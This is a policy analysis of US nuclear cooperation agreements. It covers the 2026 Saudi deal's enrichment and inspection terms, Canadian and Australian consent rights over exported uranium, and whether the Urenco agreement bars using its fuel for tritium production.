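
| | South Korea | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia (signed July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriching American-obligated uranium | Below 20 per cent, with written consent after talks in a commission | Banned | Up to 5 per cent with written consent after a study; up to 20 per cent after another |
| Enriching other uranium | No American consent right | Banned | No right in the public text; a 10-year bar reported |
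| Reprocessing | Consent required, with some advance consent | Banned | Consent required |
| American enrichment technology | Not part of the current talks | None | Possible, but not promised |
| Additional Protocol | In force | In force | Not required |

### An American plant or a ten-year wait

If the study favours enrichment, an American company could build and run the plant as a "black box", keeping Saudi staff away from the centrifuges. PBS's *Critics warn U.S. nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia could fuel proliferation* describes the whole 30-year programme, including any enrichment plant, as reserved for American companies. If the study goes against enrichment, the kingdom would have to wait ten years before building a plant alone or with another supplier, according to The Wall Street Journal, though this condition does not appear in the public text.

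The black box would keep the technology under American control as long as the two governments stayed on good terms. The Arms Control Association lists ways it could fail. Saudi officials might learn about the centrifuges during the joint study, or through information that the kingdom's nuclear regulator or the IAEA needs. The kingdom could also seize the plant in a dispute, or a regional war could endanger it.

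The United States is also short of enrichment capacity, and American law will stop imports of Russian reactor fuel after 2028. It isn't clear which American company would have centrifuges to spare.

If the reported ten-year bar exists, it would go further than an ordinary consent right, because it would also stop Saudi Arabia from enriching uranium that carries no US obligations, whether in its own plant or in one from another supplier. After ten years, Saudi Arabia could argue that it had waited for the period the United States agreed to. If it then used a plant from another supplier, the plant would operate under ordinary IAEA safeguards, without the extra inspections in the American agreement, unless that supplier required more.

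The bar would also give Saudi Arabia a reason to be patient. If the study did not win it an enrichment plant, the Saudi government would only have to wait for the bar to expire, whereas the Emirati ban on enrichment has no end date.

### Inspection without the Additional Protocol

Ordinary IAEA safeguards mainly check the nuclear material a country has declared. The Additional Protocol also lets inspectors visit places that hold no declared material, such as centrifuge workshops and uranium mines, and investigate signs of hidden nuclear work. The IAEA developed it in the 1990s after the discovery of secret weapons programmes in Iraq and North Korea. It is in force for 144 states and Euratom.

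American law does not require the Protocol for nuclear trade. But if an agreement omits it, a 2020 defence law requires the president to justify the omission in a report to Congress, then wait 90 days before submitting the agreement's proliferation assessment (Kerr and Nikitin). The Trump administration sent such a report in November 2025.

In place of the Protocol, the two governments signed a bilateral safeguards agreement that the IAEA would carry out. It lets inspectors enter a covered site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there, and take environmental samples. It also requires Saudi Arabia to give the IAEA a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle. The IAEA's board must approve the arrangement before any nuclear cooperation can start.

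The arrangement applies only to "covered sites", where work under the American agreement happens. Saudi mining and milling without American involvement would apparently fall outside it. If a visit to a covered site leaves a question unanswered, the two governments promise to consult the IAEA, but the text does not clearly allow inspectors to visit other sites. These rules would help inspectors notice material missing from an American-built plant, but they would be much less useful for finding a secret plant, which is the main purpose of the Protocol.

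IAEA head Rafael Grossi considers the inspection terms satisfactory. He may be right about the sites included, but the critics are mostly worried about sites the terms don't cover.

Saudi Arabia's record is another reason for caution. For years it relied on a simplified arrangement meant for countries with very little nuclear material, and it gave this up only in 2024, after repeated IAEA requests.

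### Secret letters and a condition about Israel

The administration sent Congress two classified side letters along with the agreement. According to press reports, one covers preference for American suppliers, and the letters may also contain the black-box terms and the ten-year bar. The public text commits Saudi Arabia to work with "Qualified Suppliers" of reactors and fuel, but the two governments can add any company to that list, including non-American ones. The agreement's value to American industry therefore depends partly on promises that the public can't read. Earlier agreements also had classified annexes, but here the secret part may include the limits on enrichment.

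Several senators from both parties asked the administration to release the letters, and it refused. In WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*, an Associated Press report, Senator Jeff Merkley said he had read the letters and saw no reason to keep them secret. Republican Senator Todd Young said members of Congress should be suspicious of side deals to such a consequential agreement.

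The day after he announced the deal, Trump said it was also "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel in 2020. The agreement doesn't mention the Accords. Saudi Arabia has long said it would recognise Israel only with a clear path to a Palestinian state, which Israel rejects.

Trump can still enforce his condition. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) notes that the agreement enters into force through an exchange of diplomatic letters after the congressional review. The president could withhold the American letter and delay the whole agreement for reasons unrelated to nuclear material, but he would lose that option once the letters were exchanged.

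### The review in Congress

The 90-day review period started on 14 September 2026. Merkley and Markey introduced a resolution of disapproval in October. On 1 December they called the agreement "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race" and said they expected a Senate vote within days (Zengerle, 2026, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*).

The Senate had not voted by 4 December, when ETV Bharat published *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026). Aides in both parties expected a close result but doubted that opponents had the votes to override a veto. The agreement could take effect after 14 December by the Associated Press's count, or after 13 December by the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's.

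Democrats won both houses in the November elections but were not due to take control until January, after the review period. They will still be able to impede the agreement. Congress once made exports to China depend on a certification that China had met certain non-proliferation conditions, and it could do the same for Saudi Arabia. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, therefore concluded that the agreement would probably take effect but that the next Congress could make it difficult to carry out. A law imposing such conditions would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

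### Do rival suppliers force concessions?

Rubio argues that the agreement keeps Saudi Arabia from building its nuclear programme with China or Russia. According to Khaleej Times' *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026), the kingdom has long said that it could turn to either country if it did not work with the United States. If it turned to one of them, American companies would lose the sale and Washington would have no consent rights over the fuel.

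Saudi Arabia's range of possible suppliers is a good argument against insisting on the Emirati ban. The kingdom had already invited four foreign companies to bid for its reactors, and only KEPCO, whose design derives from an American one, obviously depended on American permission. A buyer with those options has little reason to accept a ban that 24 of the 26 American agreements don't contain.

The argument is weaker for enrichment technology. Neither Russia nor China has supplied it to Saudi Arabia, though both already had nuclear cooperation arrangements with the kingdom. Menton finds that neither has shown much interest in transferring it to customers. They also have a commercial reason to withhold it. Rosatom prefers to sell reactors with a lifetime supply of fuel, and a customer that enriches its own uranium needs less of that fuel. Russia did build centrifuge plants in China in the 1990s,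 but China already had nuclear weapons.

Rival suppliers therefore put pressure on the United States over reactors, but there is little evidence that anyone else was about to offer Saudi Arabia an enrichment plant. Dropping the Additional Protocol needs a justification other than competition, because more than 140 states have accepted it and most of them could also choose among reactor suppliers.

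The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members include the United States, Russia and China, agreed in 2011 that buyers of enrichment technology should have the Additional Protocol in force. Its guidelines aren't binding, and they allow "appropriate safeguards agreements" while the Protocol is pending. The administration might claim that its arrangement with Saudi Arabia qualifies, though nothing suggests that the kingdom plans to adopt the Protocol. Russia or China could then use the same argument to justify selling enrichment technology to other countries.

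### What Russia and China ask of their customers

Menton observes that other suppliers have historically not asked for the same assurances as the United States. They do set conditions, though. The suppliers' group expects its members to require peaceful use, physical protection and IAEA safeguards, and to control retransfers. Russia also has a say over reprocessing in some agreements, and it gave India advance consent to reprocess Russian fuel.

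Russia sometimes controls plutonium more simply, by taking back used fuel. It agreed to supply fuel for Iran's Bushehr reactor on condition that Iran return it after use. This arrangement leaves the customer with nothing to reprocess, so the supplier has little need for a right to refuse reprocessing. The United States does not usually offer to take back fuel from its power-reactor customers, so it relies more on legal promises.

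China has been willing to sell where most suppliers would not. It built power reactors in Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and does not accept inspection of all its nuclear facilities, though these reactors are under IAEA safeguards. The sales support Rubio's point that a rival may ask for less, but they were sales of reactors, not of an enrichment plant to a new nuclear customer.

### Does each exception weaken the next negotiation?

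Critics answer Rubio by pointing to the precedent for later customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* asks whether the Emiratis, and then the next country, will want the same relaxation. FDD (2026), a policy brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, makes the same objection and adds that Saudi Arabia gets billions in economic and defence support from the United States, so Washington shouldn't have to give way.

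The Emirati clause gives the Emirates a written right to raise the matter, so this is more than a guess. Other states can only argue from fairness, but such arguments have worked before. South Korea cited Japan's treatment for decades, and Reagan wanted to treat Japan and Euratom alike, which led the United States to offer both long-term consent.

Strict precedents have spread much less. After the Emirates accepted their ban, only Taiwan accepted one, and South Korea avoided one in 2015. Buyers cite the precedents that help them, so they are more likely to bring up a generous agreement than a strict one in the next negotiation.

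The damage may still be limited. Menton doubts that Washington would accept the Saudi inspection terms in a country that also buys from non-American suppliers, and few buyers can offer as much money as Saudi Arabia. But the critics have the better case on enrichment, because the United States faced little competition on that issue and set a precedent before Saudi Arabia had a reactor to fuel.

Other governments may react to one country's terms without asking for the same ones. Matthew Bunn, a proliferation expert at Harvard, told NPR that Iran would be less likely to accept intrusive inspections if Saudi Arabia did not have to.

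### The first exception in 50 years?

Thomas Countryman's claim that the Saudi deal is the first exception in 50 years is true only in a narrow sense. If the rule was that the United States does not consent to enrichment or reprocessing, it had broken that rule several times before the 2026 deal. Since 1976, when South Korea had just given up its French plant, the United States has approved reprocessing in Japan, given Euratom and India advance consent to reprocess, and agreed on a procedure for enrichment in South Korea.

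The claim is more accurate for technology. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States has never supplied enrichment or reprocessing technology to a country without nuclear weapons, even in a black box. In the earlier cases, the recipients used their own plants or bought the technology elsewhere. An American-built enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia would therefore be a first, but the agreement only makes one possible. The two governments would still have to complete the study and agree in writing.

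Saudi Arabia is not the first partner without the Additional Protocol. Argentina and Brazil also have agreements with the United States but have not adopted it. However, their joint inspection system covers all their nuclear material, while the special inspections in Saudi Arabia would cover only the sites used for work with the United States.

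## Australia and Canada: small suppliers with rights over larger customers

Canada and Australia have no nuclear weapons and rely on the United States for protection. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) notes that Australia has increased its reliance on nuclear deterrence. Yet the United States must get Canadian or Australian consent before it reprocesses their uranium or passes it to another country. American utilities need the uranium that both countries sell. According to GAO's *Nuclear Material* (2016), Australia and Canada supplied 47 per cent of the uranium delivered to American power reactors in 2015, while American mines supplied 6 per cent.

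### Canada's new conditions

India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion in CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, and said the explosion was peaceful and so didn't break the promise. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days and ended it in 1976.

In December 1974 Canada announced stricter terms for all its customers. They had to promise not to use Canadian material, equipment or technology in any nuclear explosive, including one they called peaceful. IAEA safeguards had to cover whatever Canada supplied for as long as it was in use. Canada also wanted consent rights over retransfer, reprocessing, enrichment beyond 20 per cent, and storage of the resulting plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

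Canada applied these terms to existing contracts as well as new ones. It gave customers a year to renegotiate and then extended the deadline to the end of 1976. The European Community and Japan still had not agreed, so Canada stopped shipping uranium to them at the start of 1977.

### A year without Canadian uranium

France was one obstacle because it had nuclear weapons and had not joined the NPT. Nuclear material could move freely within Euratom, so uranium that Canada sold to West Germany could end up in France. The Press' *Canada, Common Market near nuclear accord* (1977) reported a compromise in February. France would declare that it did not need Canadian uranium and would not import any, directly or through another country, without a safeguards agreement with Canada.

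The remaining issue was whether the Europeans could reprocess used fuel without a supplier's permission, as they wanted. The two sides did not settle it until January 1978.

Canada also needed an understanding with the United States, because American plants enriched Canadian uranium for other countries. The enriched uranium carried both Canadian and American conditions, which officials called double labelling. NZPA-Reuter reported in November 1977 that an interim agreement between the two governments had cleared the way for shipments to Japan and Europe to resume. Canada's external affairs minister, Don Jamieson, said the agreement gave Canada control over uranium that the United States bought and then sold to third countries. He and the energy minister admitted that it did not solve every double-labelling problem.

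Canada and Euratom exchanged letters on 16 January 1978, just over a year after the halt began. The letters, published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, allow reprocessing, enrichment beyond 20 per cent, and storage of plutonium and highly enriched uranium "only according to conditions agreed upon in writing between the parties". Japan signed a protocol with Canada on 22 August 1978 that tightened their older agreement and gave Canada similar consent rights. The agreement with Japan, as reproduced by the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, and the Euratom letters both cover later shipments only if the supplier gives written notice beforehand, so a buyer knows before delivery whether Canadian conditions will apply.

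Canada thus won a written condition on European reprocessing nearly two months before President Carter signed the 1978 Act. The United States then spent 17 years trying to get a comparable right from Euratom. Although the United States was far more powerful, its presidents renewed the export waiver every year, whereas Canada had stopped deliveries. Canada's timing also helped. Uranium prices had risen several-fold since 1973, Australia's big new mines had not opened, and European utilities could not easily replace the Canadian supply. Euratom had less to fear from an American cut-off because it could buy enrichment elsewhere.

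Canada held a case-by-case veto over European reprocessing only briefly. The 1978 letters included an interim arrangement on enrichment, reprocessing and storage, and *Atomic energy*, from Canada's Department of External Affairs, records the 1981 exchange of letters that replaced it. Under the new terms, Canada in effect consented in advance to reprocessing within a nuclear programme that the Community had described to it. Canada had gained its veto by cutting off supply and then agreed to use it sparingly, much as the United States later did with Japan.

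### Australia sets terms before it sells

Australia began as a recipient of nuclear cooperation, under an agreement with the United States dated June 1956 in the timeline of the Australian Safeguards and Non-proliferation Office (ASNO). By the 1970s, mining companies had found large uranium deposits in the Northern Territory, and a public inquiry led by judge Russell Fox examined whether Australia should mine and export the uranium. Prime Minister Malcolm Fraser announced a safeguards policy in May 1977, three months before his government approved new mining.

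Canada had to renegotiate with customers who already held contracts. Australia had few contracts at the time, so it could make its terms a condition of most sales from the start. Buyers without nuclear weapons had to belong to the NPT, nuclear-armed buyers had to promise peaceful use, and all had to sign a treaty with Australia before any uranium left the country. Australia later also required non-nuclear-weapon states to have the Additional Protocol. Geoscience Australia's *Australia's Energy Commodity Resources 2026 Uranium and Thorium* (2026) confirms that all exports still go to countries with such a treaty.

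Each treaty requires Australian consent for three acts:

- retransfer to a third country;
- enrichment to 20 per cent uranium-235 or more;
- reprocessing.

Australia's right over enrichment applies only at 20 per cent or above, so it is narrower than the American right, which covers all enrichment of American-obligated uranium. A customer can turn Australian uranium into ordinary reactor fuel without Australia's consent, but needs consent to make highly enriched uranium.

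### Where the uranium has gone

ASNO tracks the material through annual reports from partner governments. Its 2023–24 report gives the following stocks for 31 December 2023.

| Australian-obligated material | Tonnes | Where it was |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted uranium | 150,546 | Canada, China, European Union, Japan, South Korea, Russia, UK, United States |
| Natural uranium | 38,483 | Canada, China, European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, UK, United States |
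| Uranium in enrichment plants | 27,932 | China, European Union, Japan, UK, United States |
| Low-enriched uranium | 21,547 | Canada, China, European Union, Japan, Mexico, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, UK, Ukraine, United States |
| Plutonium in irradiated fuel | 232 | Canada, China, European Union, Japan, Mexico, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, UK, United States |
| Separated plutonium | 11.1 | European Union, Japan, UK |
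| Total as published | 238,741 | |

The table lists the countries in each category but not the tonnage each one holds, so it does not show how much the United States has. The United States appears in every category except separated plutonium.

The figure for separated plutonium may be a misprint, because the six categories add up to about ten tonnes more than the published total. The sum would match the total if the figure were 1.1 tonnes. The difference matters because a bomb needs only a few kilograms of plutonium.

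Trade figures show the American share more clearly. In 2023 Australia sent 2,119 tonnes of uranium concentrate to the United States, 40 per cent of its exports and slightly more than it sent to Canada. Another 443 tonnes of uranium arrived in the United States that year for enrichment and 163 tonnes for fuel fabrication. These flows change quickly because they depend on where conversion plants have spare capacity. In 2021 Canada took 76 per cent of Australian exports and the United States 13 per cent, according to ASNO's *Output 1.3*.

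Nearly two-thirds of the stock is depleted uranium left over from enrichment, most of it unlikely to be used soon. But Australia's conditions still apply to material long after it is sold. ASNO's *Cost Recovery Implementation Statement* says the office now tracks about five times as much material as when it introduced its charge on uranium producers. Australia's rights therefore cover more material each year, but its power to withhold supply still depends on the next few deliveries.

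### What Australia has approved in advance

Australia applies its three consent rights differently from one customer to another.

| Partner | Current agreement in force | Reprocessing of Australian-obligated material |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2010 | Only if both governments agree |
| Euratom | 2012, replacing one of 1982 | Advance consent |
| Japan | 1982 | Advance consent for an agreed programme |
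| China | 2007 | Consent required, apparently not yet given |
| India | 2015 | Advance consent on the terms of India's 2010 arrangement with Washington |

The United States has no commercial reprocessing plant in operation, so Australia's right over American reprocessing has had little practical effect. Its right over retransfers matters more, because American companies regularly send enriched uranium and fuel abroad. Australia generally allows these shipments in advance if the destination country also has an agreement with Australia. Without this advance consent, each shipment would need a separate decision. In 2023 about 2,100 tonnes of Australian-obligated uranium moved between jurisdictions for enrichment, fuel fabrication or use in reactors, including 166 tonnes to reactors in Ukraine.

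Australia gave Japan advance consent to reprocess in 1982, six years before the United States did. Euratom has had similar terms with Australia since 1982. Britain left Euratom's agreement with Australia at the end of 2020 and now has its own. All the separated plutonium in the table is in Japan, the Euratom countries or Britain.

China may use Australian uranium only at civil facilities on an agreed list, and it must get Australia's consent before reprocessing it. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) reports no separated Australian-obligated plutonium in China. China, a nuclear-weapon state and permanent member of the Security Council, accepted these terms from a country with a small fraction of its population because it wanted the uranium.

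The Indian agreement was an exception to Australia's NPT rule. Australia tied its consent to reprocessing to the terms the United States had agreed with India in 2010, including the two dedicated plants that India had yet to build. At the end of 2023, India held only natural uranium from Australia, so it had no used Australian fuel to reprocess. John Carlson, a former head of ASNO, criticised the agreement before it took effect, partly because he doubted that India would report enough for Australia to track Australian material through the Indian fuel cycle.

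Australia has given up the least of its consent rights over enrichment to 20 per cent or more. ASNO's inventory lists no highly enriched uranium, which suggests that customers hold none under an Australian obligation.

### Has Australia ever said no?

There is no well-documented case of Australia refusing a customer's request to reprocess or retransfer Australian uranium, or holding up a shipment as the US Congress held up Tokyo Electric's in 1978. ASNO lists the problems it handled abroad in 2023–24: someone opened a container of uranium concentrate on its way to a customer, another container was damaged in storage, and attacks on shipping in the Red Sea disrupted deliveries. None involved a dispute over consent.

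This is weak evidence that the rights have no effect. Governments usually consult informally before making a formal request, and a customer that expects a refusal may not ask. The 20 per cent rule may deter requests in this way, although most power reactors don't need such fuel. A refusal could also have stayed confidential.

Australia has been more willing to stop sales. In 1983 the Hawke government halted uranium exports to France over French nuclear tests in the South Pacific. It lifted the ban in 1986, although France did not stop testing until 1996. In 2014 Prime Minister Tony Abbott suspended uranium sales to Russia over its actions in Ukraine. The only Australian-obligated material that ASNO now lists in Russia is depleted uranium.

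Canada halted uranium supplies to get conditions on its own uranium, at a time when buyers had few alternatives. Australia banned sales to France to press it to change its weapons policy, but uranium was plentiful and France had other sellers. A supplier that buyers can replace has little bargaining power, though the market was not the only reason Australia failed, since it was also demanding much more than Canada had.

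Buyers can also avoid the conditions altogether. In 2015 the United States bought 37 per cent of its reactor uranium from Kazakhstan, Russia and Uzbekistan. According to GAO, uranium from Uzbekistan and Namibia carried no obligations because neither country had a nuclear cooperation agreement with Washington. Kazakhstan and Russia had agreements but had sent some material outside them, also without obligations. If Australia used its veto often, American utilities could buy more from such sellers.

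### Are the rights only nominal?

Australian critics of uranium exports make two main complaints. They say advance consent turns a veto into a formality, because Australia approves a whole programme and then watches plutonium accumulate. They also say the accounting rules let companies move the Australian label from one batch of uranium to another, so nobody controls the uranium Australia actually sold.

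The complaint about advance consent is stronger. Japan built up its large plutonium stock with standing approval from Australia as well as the United States. The Australian government responds that it examines a customer's fuel-cycle programme before approving it, and that the plutonium stays under IAEA safeguards and Australian conditions afterwards. That reasonably addresses fears of theft or diversion, but it does not explain why Australia should approve the separation of plutonium before a customer has reactors ready to use it.

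Obligation swaps are common in the United States. If one plant holds Australian-obligated uranium and another holds the same amount and type without obligations, the two can exchange the labels without moving the uranium. GAO counted 817 exchanges between American facilities from October 2003 to November 2015, and 92 per cent of them involved Australian or Canadian obligations. Companies carried out nearly all of them, for commercial reasons. Some utilities wanted fuel without obligations because it needed less paperwork, and swaps also avoided the cost and risk of moving uranium by road. Contractors at the Energy Department's laboratories and weapons sites carried out only 14, mainly because a storage vault was closing.

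The government defends swaps by citing the principle of equivalence, under which Australia has rights over as much material after a swap as before. This protects what matters, the quantity of material under those rights, provided the records are accurate.

GAO tested the American tracking system and found it generally reliable, but some plants had taken on more obligations in swaps than their stock could cover. Some of these "negative obligation balances" lasted for long periods. A company could correct a negative balance with uranium that carried no obligations, but the American stock of such low-enriched uranium was shrinking. GAO warned that if this stock ran too low, the United States might break its agreements. The Energy Department replied that the stock was sufficient and that it needed no early-warning system.

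Australia would have trouble detecting such a problem on its own. The United States sends it one annual national balance, without figures for each plant, and most such reports do not show how many swaps occurred. Campaigners also complain that ASNO will not publish its detailed administrative arrangements with other governments or a country-by-country account of separated plutonium. ASNO says its arrangements with partners and its permits for Australian exporters let it respond when someone breaks the rules. In 2023 it began work with several partners on a common reporting format, which it expects to reduce human error. Better reports would help ASNO check the totals, but outsiders still could not judge how it uses its consent rights unless it also published its decisions.

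The obligations limit the United States, though more through the promise of peaceful use than through any Australian veto. By 2015 most low-enriched uranium in the United States carried foreign obligations, and the Energy Department held that it could not use that material to make tritium for nuclear weapons. The department considered label swaps as one way to save its remaining unobligated uranium for tritium production, but swaps could help only while American companies still had unobligated uranium to exchange.

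## When the United States is the bound party: European and Australian enrichment technology

American nuclear warheads contain tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that the United States makes in a nuclear power station. The country's only large commercial enrichment plant could fuel that station, but it uses European centrifuges, and the United States has promised three European governments that it will use them only for peaceful purposes. The Energy Department therefore keeps the plant's uranium out of the tritium reactor and finds other fuel at considerable expense.

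### Why a power station makes material for warheads

Tritium makes a warhead more powerful. Garvey explains that a typical weapon has two stages. In the first, tritium gas fuses with deuterium, another form of hydrogen, and releases neutrons that split more of the plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Half of any stock of tritium decays within 12.3 years, so a country with such weapons must keep replacing it.

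Until 1988 the United States made most of its tritium in government reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2018), the last of them closed that year because of safety concerns, and for the next decade the Energy Department recycled tritium from warheads it was dismantling. Recycling could not continue indefinitely, so in 1998 the department decided to make new tritium in commercial reactors, after also considering a particle accelerator and an existing test reactor.

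The reactors belong to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), an electricity company owned by the federal government. Power reactors normally contain boron rods that absorb surplus neutrons. At TVA's Watts Bar 1 reactor, some of the rods hold lithium instead, which produces tritium when it absorbs neutrons. After about 18 months, TVA removes these rods and sends them to Savannah River, where the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) extracts the tritium. The reactor has made tritium since 2003 while generating electricity for ordinary customers.

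This arrangement mixed civilian power with weapons production, which the United States had kept apart since the 1960s. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2014) reports that several agencies reviewed the problem in 1998 and found no law or treaty against using a commercial reactor. They thought it helped that the government owned this one. They also advised the department to use only American fuel that was "unencumbered by peaceful use pledges", and believed there were "ample supplies" of it.

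### What counts as unobligated fuel

The Energy Department holds that every step in making the fuel, including mining, conversion and enrichment, must be free of foreign conditions. Uranium from an American mine becomes obligated if it passes through European centrifuges.

The department has worked hard to meet this standard. From 1948, the government set aside uranium-rich public land for defence. By 2014, only one conversion plant and one mill in the United States could process uranium without creating an obligation. A Canadian company owned the mill, but this did not matter because the mill's methods were originally American.

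Enrichment was the weak point. The government privatised the United States Enrichment Corporation in 1998, and the company, which became USEC, ran the last plant using American technology, at Paducah in Kentucky. The plant was more than 60 years old and used a lot of electricity, so its fuel cost more than its competitors'. The Department of Energy paid the Tennessee Valley Authority the difference. USEC stopped enriching uranium at Paducah in May 2013 and filed for bankruptcy protection the following March.

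### Urenco and the Washington Agreement

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together, and Urenco grew out of that agreement. In 2014 the British and Dutch governments each owned a third of the company, and two German utilities shared the remaining third.

Urenco's plant near Eunice, New Mexico, has the annual capacity to meet about a third of American reactors' enrichment needs, according to Power Magazine's *DOE Issues $2.7B Orders to Scale Domestic Nuclear LEU and HALEU Enrichment*, and in January 2026 it was still the country's only large commercial enrichment plant.

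Before the company could bring its centrifuges to the United States, the four governments had to agree on the terms. They signed the Washington Agreement in July 1992, and it took effect in February 1995. The United States treated it as an executive agreement, so it did not need Senate approval.

Article III limits what the United States may do with the centrifuges, the plant and the nuclear material there, which "shall only be used for peaceful, non-explosive purposes". The same limit applies to "special nuclear material" that the centrifuges produce, and to any further special nuclear material made with it. The agreement defines special nuclear material as plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. The definition does not include tritium, which American law classes separately as a by-product.

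### Does Article III forbid making tritium?

The United States clearly may not put Urenco's uranium in a bomb, or extract plutonium from the used fuel for one. It is less clear whether TVA may burn that uranium in a reactor that also makes tritium. In a May 2012 Congressional Research Service memorandum, Garvey found that the text allows two readings.

On the broad reading, burning the uranium in such a reactor breaks the promise. Article III says the uranium shall "only" be used peacefully, and the operator is using it partly to irradiate lithium to make tritium for warheads. This is a breach even though the reactor mainly generates electricity. It is also a breach even though tritium is not special nuclear material, because the restriction applies to the uranium.

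The narrow reading starts from the clause about further material, which extends the restriction to special nuclear material made with Urenco's uranium. On this reading, the clause leaves out other products. Article III would then bar the United States from using the centrifuges to make highly enriched uranium for weapons, and from extracting plutonium for weapons from fuel that Urenco enriched. Tritium isn't special nuclear material, so TVA could make it with Urenco's fuel.

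Garvey raises two objections to the broad reading. First, it makes the clause about further material redundant, a result courts try to avoid when interpreting a text. If the restriction on Urenco's uranium already covers every later use, however indirect, the drafters had no reason to mention plutonium separately.

But the clause would still matter on the broad reading. Suppose a utility burns Urenco's fuel only to generate electricity, and years later the government extracts the plutonium for weapons. The utility used the uranium peacefully, so the restriction on the uranium might not cover the plutonium, but the additional clause ensures that the plutonium is covered. Tritium production is different because the operator puts the lithium in the reactor before burning the fuel.

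The other objection is that the broad reading goes too far. A power station running on Urenco's fuel supplies the general grid, and some of that electricity reaches military bases. If every indirect military benefit counts, selling fuel to an ordinary utility could break the agreement. GAO adds that, on this reading, uranium enriched with electricity from obligated fuel would arguably become obligated too. The Paducah enrichment plant bought its power from TVA, although that power came from a coal-fired station.

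The 1995 agreement between the United States and Euratom addresses this problem in an agreed minute, which counts supplying power to a military base from any network and making medical isotopes for a military hospital as peaceful purposes. Garvey points out that the parties would hardly have needed to say so if they had read that agreement's restriction narrowly. The minute belongs to a different agreement, but it shows that governments can exempt ordinary electricity without also allowing tritium for weapons.

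The main argument against the narrow reading is that the Energy Department has consistently refused to use obligated fuel for tritium. American courts give "great weight" to the executive branch's interpretation of an international agreement, and later practice also counts under the international rules on interpreting treaties. However, Garvey found no written legal analysis behind the department's position, though he thought a secret one might exist. The European governments' practice should count too, and it seems to have been more relaxed.

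Garvey did not choose between the readings. The word "only" and the way a tritium reactor works modestly favor the broad reading, but the drafters could easily have named tritium and did not.

An NNSA official told the Congressional Research Service in 2011 that the Euratom agreement was also an obstacle, because it rules out "any military purpose". That explanation is weak. The agreement covers "equipment", which it defines as complete reactors and anything else the two sides jointly designate, and the State Department later told GAO that they had designated no enrichment technology.

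### The later agreements with France and Australia

In 2014 GAO examined the Washington Agreement together with two others that cover foreign enrichment technology in the United States.

| Agreement | Technology | Partners | What it provides on tritium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1992 | Urenco's centrifuges | Britain, Germany, Netherlands | Not mentioned |
| SILEX, 1999 | Australian laser enrichment | Australia | Covered as a by-product, so probably banned for weapons |
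| Paris, 2011 | The same type of centrifuge, for a plant that the French company AREVA planned in Idaho | Britain, France, Germany, Netherlands | Not mentioned |

The Paris Agreement repeats the essential wording of Article III, so it has the same ambiguity.

Australia got a clearer promise for SILEX, a method of separating uranium isotopes with lasers. The United States may not use the technology, or material produced through it, for a nuclear explosive or for any military purpose. The agreement's definition of "material" includes by-products, and the way reactors make tritium fits that definition. When President Clinton sent the agreement to Congress in 1999, he confirmed that the assurances to Australia ruled out tritium production, as well as use in weapons and naval reactors.

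The SILEX agreement is a Section 123 agreement, although it covered technology coming into the United States. Australia obtained much the same promise from the United States that the United States asks of its own customers. It did so for a method that was still not ready for commercial use 15 years later.

### Law and policy

GAO concluded that only the Australian agreement probably forbids tritium production for weapons. For the two centrifuge agreements, the Energy Department relied on a mix of law and policy, and it often told Congress, without explaining why, that international agreements required its practice.

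The policy reasons mostly concern the United States' position as a supplier. State Department officials feared that if the United States made tritium with foreign-obligated fuel, its own customers would claim the right to make tritium for weapons with American-obligated fuel. The agreement with India explicitly bans this, but others are less specific. The officials also thought it would be inconsistent for the United States to read its customers' peaceful-use promises strictly and its own loosely. NNSA officials added that Urenco's governments might want something in return, such as weaker rules on guarding nuclear material.

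The United States might have wanted its own enrichment plant even without Article III. The State Department did not think a country with nuclear weapons should depend on a foreign company for its defence needs. The NNSA also wanted to keep its knowledge of how enrichment plants work, which helps it detect secret ones.

Urenco itself takes the narrow reading. Before signing fuel contracts with TVA in 2006 and 2010, it raised the question with the Joint Committee, through which the British, Dutch and German governments supervise the company. According to a Urenco legal memorandum, the company's managers told the committee in July 2005 that TVA could use the fuel in any of its reactors, including one that made tritium. The committee confirmed the restriction on special nuclear material, but company officials said it placed no limits on the TVA contract. TVA officials told GAO that Urenco had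 consistently given them the same interpretation.

State Department officials replied that a private company's opinion has no weight in interpreting an agreement between governments. That applies to Urenco's own view but less to that of the committee, whose members represent the other three parties. The evidence is still weak, because GAO had only Urenco's account of the meeting, and Urenco stood to win a contract. A decision not to restrict a sale is also less than a formal statement that Article III allows tritium production.

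If Urenco's account is right, the United States has applied its promise to Britain, Germany and the Netherlands more strictly than those governments have. Its own interests help explain this. The United States relies on the peaceful-use promises that many other countries have made to it in nuclear cooperation agreements, and loosening its own promise could weaken theirs.

### What the European governments could do

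Article III imposes a peaceful-use obligation but gives the British, German and Dutch governments no right of consent, so TVA does not ask them before it loads a reactor. If the United States adopted the narrow reading, it could put fuel it already had from Urenco into Watts Bar 1, and the three governments could not physically prevent it.

The governments could ask for talks under Article XII, which provides that the parties "shall consult as necessary" on questions of interpretation or implementation. Garvey contrasts this with the Euratom agreement, which also provides for mediation, conciliation or arbitration. He also found no way for a private party to force the Energy Department to change its position. Beyond consultation, the governments would have to rely on ordinary pressure, such as protesting publicly, refusing to share more technology or telling Urenco to stop selling to TVA.

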